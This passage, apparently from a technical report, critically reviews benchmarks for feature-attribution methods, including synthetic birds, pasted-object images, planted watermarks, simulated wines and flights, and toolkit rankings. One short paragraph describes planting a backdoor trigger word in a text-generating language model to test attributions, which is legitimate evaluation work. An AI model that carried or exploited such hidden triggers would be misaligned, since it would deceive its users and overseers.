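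But a change of 0.01 measures the local slope. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = x_3 = 0.5$, the sum is 0.77. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 reduces the sum by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for $x_2$ and 0.0014 for $x_3$. If the network's output follows the sum, the reference ranks $x_1$ last, even though setting $x_1$ to zero would reduce the sum by 0.5, compared with 0.18 for $x_2$ and 0.09 for $x_3$.

### Nine methods on three kinds of data

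Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods, though only LIME and KernelSHAP on all three kinds of data. T-SHAP, in two versions, applies Shapley values to stretches of time, and LORE fits a decision tree around the input. The main score, SIM, measures the overlap between the attribution and the reference when each is treated as a distribution of importance, with 1 for identical distributions:

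| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The plain gradient scores almost perfectly on tables because of the reference used, as it did with OpenXAI's logistic regressions. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT score lower because they measure contributions from a baseline of zero, which is a different quantity from the reference. On silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole part, the gradient has no such advantage and the three methods score almost the same.

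The silhouette ranking also depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest SIM but the best results on the two other measures, including 0.932 on a test of whether important pixels outrank randomly chosen ones. The plain gradient gets 0.500 on that test, the same as chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. These methods can therefore find the bird without identifying which of its parts matter.

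On time series, RISE came first and KernelSHAP failed almost completely. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP did badly because it treats each time step as a separate feature, and they take RISE's result as a sign that perturbation methods suit sequential data. The experiment can't support the second conclusion, because they tested only perturbation methods on the time series, with no gradient-based methods for comparison.

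The study reports no control, so it is also unclear how good 0.522 is. If the reference importance were spread evenly over half of the time steps, a flat attribution would get a SIM of 0.5. On tables, if the reference importances were in the ratio 4:2:1, like the weights in the labelling rule, a flat attribution would get 0.76. Having only three features to compare raises SIM by itself, though Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the higher scores on tables to the simplicity of the task.

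The time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, compared with 0.89 for silhouettes and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this does not invalidate the reference. They are right, because $g$ records what the classifier does even when its prediction is wrong. A mask showing where the informative feature was placed would be much less trustworthy with such a weak model.

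### Earlier benchmarks for time series

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make too broad a claim when they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed a synthetic ground-truth framework for time series. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) generated series with known informative features and scored attributions by precision and recall. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) used the same generation process to build 60 univariate and 60 multivariate datasets, varying the position and size of the informative part. Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) packages this kind of data generation for reuse.

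These benchmarks use a mask to mark where the generator placed the signal. If the network ignores the signal, the mask stays the same, but $g$ would be zero. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) scores attributions against known locations and also by perturbing the series. The perturbations measure how the model responds, but they are used as a removal test and don't provide a reference answer for each segment.

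The claim is easier to defend if it covers only reference values measured on the trained model by removing parts of the object. Even this narrower claim needs care, because MotionBench-XAI, also from 2026, uses the network under test to compute reference Shapley values for movement data.

### When either of two parts is enough

The formula for $g$ fails when parts can replace each other. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak or its tail, and either is enough for an output of 1. When both are present, removing only one changes nothing, so each gets an importance of 0, although removing both would reduce the output to 0. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, because whichever part is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

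Now let the feet add another 0.1, and let the network ignore the eyes and wings:

| Part | Single removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tail | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feet | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 |
| Wings | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. On single deletion, a method that computed the Shapley values perfectly would score 0.5, the same as random numbers, while one that credited only the feet would score 1. On SIM, the Shapley values would score 0.09.

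Parts in FunnyBirds are often redundant. With 50 classes picked at random from 2,592 combinations, the four parts left after removing one should still fit only one class about 92% of the time. The training target is then the same as for the complete bird, so a network that learned its task perfectly would predict the same probability with or without the part. The logit can still fall, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The single deletion score may therefore rank parts by changes that barely affect the prediction, which could be one reason so many methods score poorly on it.

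Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. Some of their completeness scores handle redundancy better. One accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the class, so an attribution could mark either the beak or the tail. Another, the deletion check, removes all the marked parts together and tests whether the predicted class changes. In the example, an attribution would pass only if it marked both the beak and the tail.

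But their distractibility score, which penalises marking unimportant parts, removes parts one at a time and counts a part as unimportant if its removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. The beak and tail both count as unimportant by this test, so an attribution that marks them passes the deletion check but loses points on distractibility. FunnyBirds therefore handles redundant parts in only some of its scores. The framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues doesn't handle them in any, because it uses only single removals.

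The images FunnyBirds can already generate would support a better evaluation based on exact Shapley values for the parts. Five parts have 32 subsets, so computing these values would require rendering 32 versions of each test image, or 16,000 images in total. The training set includes birds with any number of missing parts, so none of these versions would fall outside the network's training distribution. Hesse and colleagues argue that it is not yet sensible to evaluate explanations beyond individual parts, because most methods give each feature its own score. Shapley values also give each part a single score, so this argument does not rule them out. They are only one of several ways to divide credit among the parts, but they would not assign zero to both halves of a redundant pair.

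### Clean removal compared with blanked photographs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, applied part of the design to real photographs. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tuned existing classifiers on a training set in which half of the images had one patch blanked. They then computed the rank correlation between each patch's attribution and the drop in the logit when that patch was blanked.

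The highest correlation for a general-purpose method on a ResNet-50 was 0.255, for Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236. Without the fine-tuning, Grad-CAM led by 0.342 to 0.261, so unfamiliar inputs can change which method comes first. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.89, which means the order stayed mostly the same, at least with only one patch missing.

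BagNet, which classifies an image by combining evidence from small patches it processes separately, scored 0.797 on ImageNet and had the highest overall score in FunnyBirds. Single removal assumes that each part of the image acts independently. BagNet's design nearly meets this assumption, which gives it an advantage on this kind of test.

Fine-tuning makes a blank patch familiar to the network, but it can't show what was behind the object. The patch may cover half of a dog's head and some grass, and there is no photograph of the same scene without the head. A synthetic scene can be rendered again without the part, which avoids the kind of bird-shaped hole that made the indigo bunting result ambiguous. If removing a FunnyBird's wings doesn't change the output, the output didn't depend on the wings in that image.

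The test is still artificial in many ways. The birds are cartoons with five parts, and the background contains no information about the class, so it offers no shortcuts for the networks to learn, such as differences between hospital scanners. Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. The scores also don't measure whether an attribution is correct within a part. And because Hesse and colleagues add up the pixel scores in each part, a flat heatmap would rank the parts by size and could score well if the network relied most on the largest parts.

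The network is also trained on birds with missing parts, so it must learn to use the eyes when the tail or wings are gone. It could ignore the eyes if it were trained only on complete birds whose other parts were enough to tell the classes apart. This training makes clean removal possible, but it probably also makes parts more redundant, and removing a single part measures importance least accurately when parts are redundant.

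## Blends of real and synthetic data

Researchers can remove a beak cleanly from a FunnyBirds image because a program drew the whole bird. They can get similar control over a photograph by adding something to it, since the original photograph shows what was behind the addition. They also blend real and synthetic data by planting a signal that the model has to use or by fitting a synthetic distribution to a real dataset.

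### Photographed objects on photographed scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by pasting photographed objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Its 100,000 images are split equally among all pairings of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. They placed each object at a random location and made it take up a third to a half of the scene. They left out scenes that already contained one of these objects.

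They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. A dog should matter more to the object network than to the scene network. Their accuracy on three kinds of test image was as follows:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

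Each network did slightly better when the image contained only the part it was trained to name, which is useful evidence about the networks. The two scores near 10% are not, because objects and scenes are independent in BAM. An object on grey contains no information about the scene, so any network would be right about one time in ten.

This comparison gives the relative importance of the dog in the two networks, but not its absolute importance in either. The model contrast score is therefore a difference:

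$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

$G$ is the average attribution per pixel of the object, with each map rescaled to the range 0 to 1. A method that gives the object 0.6 in one network and 0.5 in the other gets the same score as one that gives it 0.2 and 0.1. Higher scores are better, but there is no known correct value to compare them with. The test can still detect methods that barely react to the change of network, such as guided backpropagation, which mostly kept highlighting the edges of the dog.

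Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the methods that score pixels. TCAV, which scores a whole concept such as "dog" instead of pixels, had slightly higher contrast. A second measure uses only the scene network and is how often the object gets less attribution than the piece of scenery it covers. With random attributions, this would happen in half of the images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this measure, although the plain gradient had done poorly on contrast.

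Yang and Kim also tried to vary the dog's importance gradually. They trained ten scene networks, with a dog in every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest was always one of the classes with dogs. A dog is a strong clue to the scene when only one class has dogs, but it becomes less useful as more classes have them and is useless when all ten do. When they removed the dogs from test images of bamboo forests, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points for the first six networks and changed by at most two points for the other four, so the dog's importance dropped in a single step. TCAV and Grad-CAM tracked these losses most closely, but this mainly shows that they can distinguish the first six networks from the last four.

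The third score works with any image classifier. An optimisation adjusts the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene leaves the network's outputs almost unchanged. Yang and Kim expect the attribution to the region the dog covers to change by less than 10%. Most methods gave the dog much more attribution than the original scenery in over 80% of the images, and only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient avoided this.

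The 10% limit is too strict, because a feature can start to contribute without changing the output. Suppose the output is $\max(r, s)$, where $r$ is the evidence in the dog's region and $s$ the evidence elsewhere. With $r = 0$ and $s = 1$, the output is 1 and $s$ gets all the credit. If the dog raises $r$ to 1, the output is still 1, but the Shapley values become 0.5 each. This score would count that large but correct change in attribution as an error.

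BAM keeps the textures and lighting of real photographs but loses the connections between objects and their surroundings. In ordinary photographs, a backpack is more likely to be in a bedroom than in a cornfield, so a network can use the bed as a clue to the backpack. Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM does not guarantee correct attributions for real images. They argue that a method that fails this easier test is also likely to fail harder ones, which is reasonable as long as the test identifies failures correctly.

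### Shapes hidden in crowded drawings

BAM's images can also support an absolute reference answer if the designer accepts a stronger assumption. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) places circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on busy drawings from the "Where's Waldo?" books. The network must identify which of the six kinds of shape is present. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position. The backgrounds come from the same pool for every class, with different drawings for training and testing, so they contain no information about the class. Four networks reached about 99% test accuracy, and the study takes the shape's pixels as the reference.

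That accuracy shows that the networks use the shape, but they may use only part of it, just as a graph network may recognise a planted house by its triangle alone. The surrounding pixels can matter too, because a shape's edge is visible only by its contrast with the background.

Domeniconi and colleagues used the reference mainly to test other scores. They studied class activation maps (CAMs), heatmaps that methods such as Grad-CAM make from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Researchers often grade these maps by average drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map that marks every pixel as fully important leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, even a map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere scored about as well as real methods.

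They ran ten attribution methods on the four networks and measured how well each score followed the cosine similarity between the attribution and the reference. Average drop had the lowest correlation, both on the shapes and on FunnyBirds. The best score on the shapes was their own, ARCC:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

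Coherency measures whether the attribution map stays the same when the method explains the masked image, and complexity is the share of the image that the map highlights. ROAD is a removal test that fills removed pixels by blending them with their surroundings. It compares the effect of removing the least important pixels first with the effect of removing the most important first.

ARCC's advantage over ROAD alone disappeared on FunnyBirds, possibly because ARCC rewards small maps and the dataset of shapes deliberately includes very small objects. ARCC's agreement with the reference for that dataset would then be partly due to the size of the shapes.

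### A planted signal that the network has to use

Researchers who compose an image from known parts may still not know which part the network uses. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues made a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. They took the background as the reference answer because their network was accurate on backgrounds alone. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. High accuracy on backgrounds therefore did not show that the network ignored the animals.

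Their solution is to spoil the original labels. Suppose a researcher adds a watermark to X-rays that show cancer. A network could still learn the medical signs and ignore the watermark. Zhou and colleagues first keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A network that ignores the watermark cannot expect an accuracy above

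$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the medical signs do not help predict the label, and a network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 50%. With $r = 0.8$, this limit is 80%, so a network with an expected accuracy of 90% must be using the watermark, although it may also be using the medical signs.

A network could beat the limit by luck on a small test set, but the chance falls quickly as the margin grows. With 200 test images and a limit of 50%, the chance of getting at least 60% right without the watermark is about 0.3%, and the chance of getting at least 95% right is less than one in $10^{43}$.

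The reference must also account for missing signals. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the reference every region that any of the manipulations could have changed. This also solves the problem of the graph network that predicts "ring" because it finds no house, provided the designer knows where the house would have been.

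### What the attribution methods found in the bird photographs

For their main image experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species from Flickr. They paired species that a network easily confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They then assigned the labels completely at random ($r = 0.5$) and altered part of every positive image by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding noise or a watermark. They trained 100 networks from scratch, each with a randomly chosen pair of species and type of alteration.

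Of these networks, 70% reached a test accuracy above 95%, and only these entered the analysis. The score is the share of the total attribution that falls in the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|w_i|}{\sum_{i}|w_i|}$$

A method that spread its attribution evenly across the image would score 40% for a region that covered 40% of the image. Zhou and colleagues expected a good method to score close to 100% regardless of the region's size. None of the five methods they tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did so consistently. SHAP came closest, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, which is about halfway between an even spread and a perfect score. The scores also depended on the type of alteration.

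The accuracy check proves that these networks used the altered region, but not that they ignored the rest of the photograph. For example, if a patch is one unit brighter in positive images, the network can detect the change more reliably by subtracting the brightness of the surroundings from that of the patch, because photographs differ in overall brightness. The surroundings are then a suppressor variable, like the truck's empty weight at the weighbridge. This difference has a slope of 1 for the average brightness of the patch and −1 for that of its surroundings, so a correct gradient would put only half of its attribution inside the region.

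Some of the 31% that SHAP placed elsewhere may therefore be correct. A watermark is a cleaner test than a change in brightness or hue, because its pattern is recognisable without comparing it with the rest of the image. Even with a watermark, it would be useful to replace the surroundings with those of another photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

### Shortcuts and triggers in text

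Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to text, where they tested attention weights and models that select a few words before classifying. For the selected words, they measured precision as well as recall, because a model that selected the whole text would always include the planted words and get perfect recall.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) offers a protocol for testing attribution methods on text classifiers that have learned a lexical shortcut, a word or phrase that predicts the label in the training data without being a good reason for it. The study compared many configurations of the four most popular attribution methods for text. Configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior sometimes found shortcuts better than those it had recommended. A developer looking for shortcuts should therefore not choose a configuration by its reputation or because its highlights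 look sensible.

A backdoor is a planted signal that leaves the model's ordinary task unchanged. The researcher adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some training texts and teaches the model a fixed response to it. The "Bumfuzzle" test in XAI-Units (2025) does this with a language model that writes text instead of choosing a label. The researcher can check the trigger's effect by comparing the model's responses to the same text with and without the trigger. Both versions read naturally enough, whereas deleting one of the original words from a text leaves a gap.

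### From planted signals to natural ones

A planted signal keeps the inputs realistic but makes the task artificial. The bird photographs are real, but their labels are random, and all the information about the label comes from one artificial change to the image. The network therefore doesn't need to learn anything about birds. A network that classifies natural photographs may instead combine the beak, the plumage and the background, each of which may matter only a little.

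An attribution method can find a single strong signal but miss many weak ones. Suppose a method estimates the contribution of each word in a film review with a random error of standard deviation 1. It will almost always find a planted word that contributes 10 to the output. In an ordinary review, the same total might come from 20 words that contribute 0.5 each. The method would rank each of these above a non-contributing word only 64% of the time. It would therefore look successful only on the planted word, even though its estimates are equally accurate in both cases.

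Natural shortcuts are also harder to inspect. Zhou and colleagues point out that people can measure the effect of a known artefact by adding or removing it, without an attribution method. They need attribution for the artefacts that nobody anticipated. A researcher who plants a watermark knows where to look, but hospital staff who see a highlighted corner of a scan still have to work out what the network found there. A good score shows that the heatmap contains the information, but a person may still fail to recognise it.

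As with hand-built networks, a method's failure is more informative than its success. If a method gives almost no attribution to a watermark that the network must use, nobody should rely on that method to find unknown watermarks.

### Simulated wines

Blending can also start from the statistics of a real dataset instead of its records. The XAI-Bench library by Liu and colleagues does this for a dataset of 4,898 wines, each with 11 measured properties and a quality rating from 0 to 10. It rescales the properties to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, estimates their covariance matrix and draws artificial wines from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances. A nearest-neighbour model then rates each artificial wine from the ratings of the most similar real wines.

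Because the artificial wines are Gaussian, the library can compute true Shapley values for them, as it does for its fully artificial data. The artificial wines keep the means, variances and linear correlations of the real wines, but not their individual records or any more complicated relationships between the properties. Two artificial wines with identical properties also always get the same rating, while human tasters may disagree.

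Liu and colleagues trained a decision tree on the simulated wines and another on a forest-fire dataset that they simulated in the same way, with 12 features and the burned area as the label. These are some of the results (higher is better):

| Method | Wine, true Shapley values | Wine, faithfulness | Wine, ROAR | Fires, true Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.945 | 0.528 | 0.549 | – |
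| SHAP | 0.825 | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 0.368 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| MAPLE | 0.685 | 0.034 | 0.818 | 0.804 |
| L2X | −0.108 | −0.030 | 0.664 | 0.031 |
| breakDown | −0.064 | −0.042 | 0.625 | 0.105 |
| Random | 0.004 | −0.007 | 0.698 | 0.012 |

Ranked by agreement with the true Shapley values, the first four methods are in the same order on the wine data as in the library's fully synthetic test with equal correlations. Realistic correlations therefore made little difference to this ranking. LIME and MAPLE swap places on the forest fire data, but the gap between them is small.

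The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of dataset. SHAPR agrees best with the true Shapley values of the simulated wines but has a lower ROAR score than random numbers. MAPLE has the best ROAR score but almost no faithfulness as the library defines it. Someone who simulated data to choose a method would still have to decide which score to trust.

### How close the simulation is to the real wines

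Liu and colleagues checked the simulation by comparing the distribution of each property in the real and artificial data. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $M$ is an equal mixture of the two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It averaged 0.20 for the wine properties and was 0.23 for the ratings. The corresponding values for the forest fires were 0.17 and 0.15. Liu and colleagues interpret these values as signs of a good fit.

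The divergences are less impressive when converted into shifts between normal distributions. Two normal distributions with the same spread have a divergence of 0.20 when their centres are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Some software reports the square root of the divergence, and if the library did this, the equivalent shift would be about half a standard deviation. The simulated properties have the right means, so the mismatch must be in the shapes of the distributions, such as skew, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce.

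Even if the simulation fit each property perfectly, the relationships between properties would remain untested. Suppose that $x_1$ is standard normal in the real data and that $x_2$ equals $x_1$ or $-x_1$ with equal probability. Both features are then exactly normal and their correlation is zero, so the simulation draws them independently. The divergence is zero for each feature and the covariance matrix is correct, but the simulation does not reproduce the relationship $x_2^2 = x_1^2$, which always holds in the real data.

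This changes the reference answer. For the model $f = x_2^2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, the output is 4 and the average output is 1. In the real data, knowing either feature is enough to predict 4, so the observational Shapley values are 1.5 each. In the simulation, only $x_2$ is informative, so the values are 0 and 3. A method that perfectly reproduced the real-data values would score lower because it would divide the credit evenly.

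A Gaussian cannot preserve some relationships in the wine data. For example, a random draw can have more free sulphur dioxide than total sulphur dioxide, which is impossible in a real wine.

### Comparing explanations on real test wines

For the second check, Liu and colleagues trained separate models on the real and the simulated wines, applied the same attribution method to both models on real test wines, and measured the mean squared difference between the attributions. For SHAP, the difference was 0.028 for both linear models and neural networks and 0.047 for decision trees, compared with 1.988 for random attributions.

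But the random figure depends only on the size of the random numbers, since two independent standard normal numbers have an expected squared difference of 2. Real attributions are much smaller. If a linear model with 11 independent features explained all the variance of a label with variance 1, its squared SHAP values would average $1/11$, or about 0.09. A difference of 0.028 would be almost a third of that average.

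L2X had the smallest differences, at 0.0008 to 0.0009, although its agreement with the true Shapley values was no better than chance. Its scores are small because they are scaled to add up to 1. A low error in this check can therefore mean that a method returns small or similar scores for every model. Reporting the difference relative to the typical size of the attributions would make the check easier to interpret.

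Even a convincing result would show only that SHAP gives similar attributions for the two models. Their true Shapley values could still differ, because those also depend on the distribution of the data. It is safer to treat the simulated wines as a test with plausible correlations than as a substitute for the original dataset.

### Simulated flights

Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, stayed closer to the original records. They started with over 7.6 million records of European flights from 2019, each with 42 features and a take-off delay, and sorted them into six clusters. They picked 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 altered copies of each flight, 180,000 in total. For each copy, they added noise to the continuous features, left the categorical ones, such as the airports,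 unchanged, and drew the delay at random from the range of delays in the cluster.

The average divergence for the continuous features was 0.102 (the paper also gives 0.105), about half of XAI-Bench's 0.20. Islam and colleagues call this superior performance, but the comparison favours their method, because altered copies of real flights should resemble real flights. This resemblance also weakens privacy, and a low divergence does not rule out someone recognising the original flight from its airports and approximate times.

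Keeping the airports unchanged preserves combinations of categories that a Gaussian simulation would lose. The link between features and delays is much less realistic because, within a cluster, the program draws delays at random, regardless of the features. The features can help a model identify the cluster, but the dataset does not specify how much each feature contributed to a particular delay.

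Islam and colleagues therefore take their reference from a second model, AddCBR. It predicts a delay $\hat y$ from the three most similar flights and divides it among the features:

$$\phi_j = \hat y\,\frac{x_j\,\omega_j}{\sum_k x_k\,\omega_k}$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\omega_j$ is its overall importance in XGBoost, the tree-based model under test. AddCBR's predictions are close to those of XGBoost, but two models can make similar predictions using different features, so comparing predictions does not check the attributions.

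The formula's scores also depend on the units of the features. Suppose two features have equal importance and the predicted delay is 26 minutes. The first is a waiting time of 120 minutes and the second has a value of 10, so their scores are 24 and 2. If the waiting time is recorded as 2 hours, the scores become 4.3 and 21.7. A decision tree can make the same predictions in either unit, so the reference ranking of its features should not reverse when the unit changes.

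SHAP's rankings scored 0.852 on average and LIME's 0.844 when judged against AddCBR, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This small lead is weak evidence of which method is better for a particular flight, because the standard deviation across flights was about 0.04 and there is no score for a random ranking.

A separate test multiplied feature values by two to six and compared the effect of the top five features with that of the bottom five. Across all clusters, the difference was 11.0 percentage points for SHAP's ranking and 2.6 for LIME's. Within individual clusters, both methods clearly separated the top features from the bottom ones, with differences of 7.4 to 11.4 points for SHAP and 10.1 to 11.3 for LIME. Islam and colleagues conclude that LIME's attributions are unsatisfactory and blame the way it standardises its inputs. The results within clusters do not support such a general conclusion,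 and LIME did better than SHAP in the sixth cluster.

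## The toolkits and whether their rankings agree

Many of these benchmarks come as software toolkits, so researchers can test new attribution methods on the same data and with the same scores. In the XAI-Units paper, Lee and colleagues compare seven toolkits. OpenXAI, GraphXAI, XAI-Bench, BAM and XAI-Units itself have already appeared in this report. The other two are Quantus, a library of scores by Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), and M4, a benchmark by Li and colleagues (2023) for models that process images and text. The table below is based on that comparison, with corrections where it differs from the original papers.

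| Toolkit | Data supplied | Data type | Source of the reference answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM (2019) | Photographed objects pasted onto photographed scenes | Images | Relative only: the object should matter more in one network than in another | Three, including model contrast |
| XAI-Bench (2021) | Synthetic, including simulations of two real datasets | Tables | Shapley values of the trained model | Agreement with true Shapley values, faithfulness, monotonicity, ROAR, infidelity |
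| OpenXAI (2022) | Seven real datasets, one synthetic dataset and a generator | Tables | The generator's masks; coefficients of logistic regressions | Agreement with the reference, removal, stability, fairness |
| GraphXAI (2022) | Seven real datasets, several synthetic ones and a generator | Graphs | Planted motifs; known chemical groups | Overlap with the reference, removal, stability, fairness |
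| Quantus (2022) | None | Chosen by the user | None supplied | More than 30 |
| M4 (2023) | Real and synthetic | Images and text | Partial | Faithfulness |
| XAI-Units (2025) | Synthetic tables, composite images, text with a planted trigger | Tables, images, text | Hand-built networks for tables; masks for images and text | Error against the reference, share of attribution inside a mask, infidelity, stability |

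### Corrections to the published comparison

OpenXAI has two kinds of ground truth, the masks from its SynthGauss generator and the coefficients of its logistic regressions, although Lee and colleagues list it as having none. They object, fairly, that an imperfectly trained model may not follow the masks, but this objection applies equally to the planted motifs in GraphXAI, which they list as having a ground truth.

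They also list BAM as purely synthetic, although Gevaert and colleagues note that its objects and scenes come from two photograph collections, MSCOCO and MiniPlaces. XAI-Units itself contains blended images by the same standard, because it places dinosaur pictures from Wikimedia Commons on backgrounds from a public texture collection.

XAI-Units also lacks a complete reference for some of its tests. Of its 12 data generators, six come with a reference attribution and four with a mask that only shows where the attribution should or should not fall. The other two, for shattered gradients and arbitrary Boolean formulas, have no reference.

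The comparison also describes GraphXAI and XAI-Bench as not extensible. But GraphXAI has a base class for building new attribution methods, and Liu and colleagues invite outside contributions to XAI-Bench.

The OpenXAI paper promised regular updates in 2022, and the GraphXAI paper promised new datasets and generators, but these promises don't show that the code still runs with current software in 2026. A prospective user would need to check the date of the latest release. GraphXAI's data is somewhat protected from neglect because Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, hosts it under a permanent identifier.

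### Libraries of scores

Quantus is useful to someone who already has a model and data. A hospital can load its own scans and network and compute dozens of scores, whereas BAM's scores mostly require BAM's images. But two hospitals using Quantus on different scans will get results that are hard to compare. The library also cannot be used to determine whether a network relies on the region that a radiologist marked.

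In the OpenXAI paper, Agarwal and colleagues criticised Quantus for having no fairness scores, no public rankings and "somewhat outdated" stability measures. This is a competitor's description of an early version, so it may no longer apply.

When there are many scores to choose from, it is easy to find one that favours a particular method. Suppose six equally good methods are compared on 30 independent scores. Each method has a one-in-six chance of ranking first on any score, so the chance that a given method ranks first at least once is $1 - (5/6)^{30}$, or 99.6%. Real scores are not independent, which reduces the risk, but researchers should still choose their scores before they see the results.

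M4 applies the same faithfulness scores to different kinds of data and network. This helps to show whether a method's rank depends on the data or model, but not whether the scores are good measures of faithfulness.

The OpenXAI paper gives the number of scores as 11 in one place and 22 in another. Eight scores measure faithfulness and three measure stability. The 22 probably includes a fairness comparison for each of these 11, which shows how much the score differs between two groups of people, such as men and women. Agarwal and colleagues treat a large difference as evidence that the attribution method is unfair.

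On Adult Income with a logistic regression, gradient times input and SHAP had the most notable differences between men and women on PGU, the change in the predicted probability when noise disturbs the unimportant features. But these differences may not reflect attribution quality. In a logistic regression, the effect of small noise on the probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.09 at 0.1. If the model gives women lower probabilities of a high income, their PGU will be lower for every attribution method. The absolute difference will also be largest for methods with a high overall PGU, which was about 0.125 for gradient times input and SHAP, compared with 0.065 for the plain gradient.

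### SHAP and LIME trade places

The toolkits do not agree on the better of the two most popular methods. SHAP beats LIME on XAI-Bench's simulated wines, and LIME beats SHAP on OpenXAI's home-equity data (HELOC). The two experiments differ in their data, model, baseline and definition of importance. More of the toolkits' results help to separate these causes (higher is better throughout):

| Toolkit and score | Data | Model | SHAP | LIME |
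|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-Bench, faithfulness | Synthetic | Neural network | 0.651 | 0.524 |
| XAI-Bench, faithfulness | Simulated wines | Decision tree | 0.534 | 0.368 |
| XAI-Bench, faithfulness | Simulated forest fires | Decision tree | 0.571 | 0.449 |
| OpenXAI, PGI | Synthetic | Neural network | 0.092 | 0.117 |
| OpenXAI, PGI | HELOC | Logistic regression | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| OpenXAI, PGI | Adult Income | Logistic regression | 0.062 | 0.126 |

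SHAP wins every comparison in XAI-Bench, while LIME wins every one in OpenXAI. The difference between real and synthetic data can't explain this reversal, because the rankings differ even when both toolkits use synthetic data. Model type can't explain it either, because both toolkits include neural networks trained on synthetic data.

A better explanation is that the metrics define importance differently. A method scores well on PGI if it finds the steepest slopes, and on XAI-Bench's faithfulness if it finds the features that contributed most to the output. For $f = 3a + b$ at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, LIME estimates the slopes, $(3, 1)$, which score better on PGI. If the features are independent and average zero, SHAP returns the contributions, $(0.3, 2)$. Replacing each feature with its average changes the output by the same amounts, so SHAP gets a faithfulness of 1 and LIME gets −1.

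Changing the baseline can remove the disagreement. If $b$ averages 2 instead of 0, SHAP returns $(0.3, 0)$, so both methods rank $a$ first and get the best possible result on both scores.

XAI-Bench's infidelity results support this explanation. Like PGI, infidelity adds noise to the features. On the synthetic data, SHAP's infidelity was 0.050 and LIME's was 0.053 (lower is better), with standard deviations of about 0.02. They tied at 0.234 on the wine data, and on the forest fire data SHAP scored 0.075 and LIME 0.077. SHAP's lead from the faithfulness test had almost disappeared, although the data, models and methods were the same.

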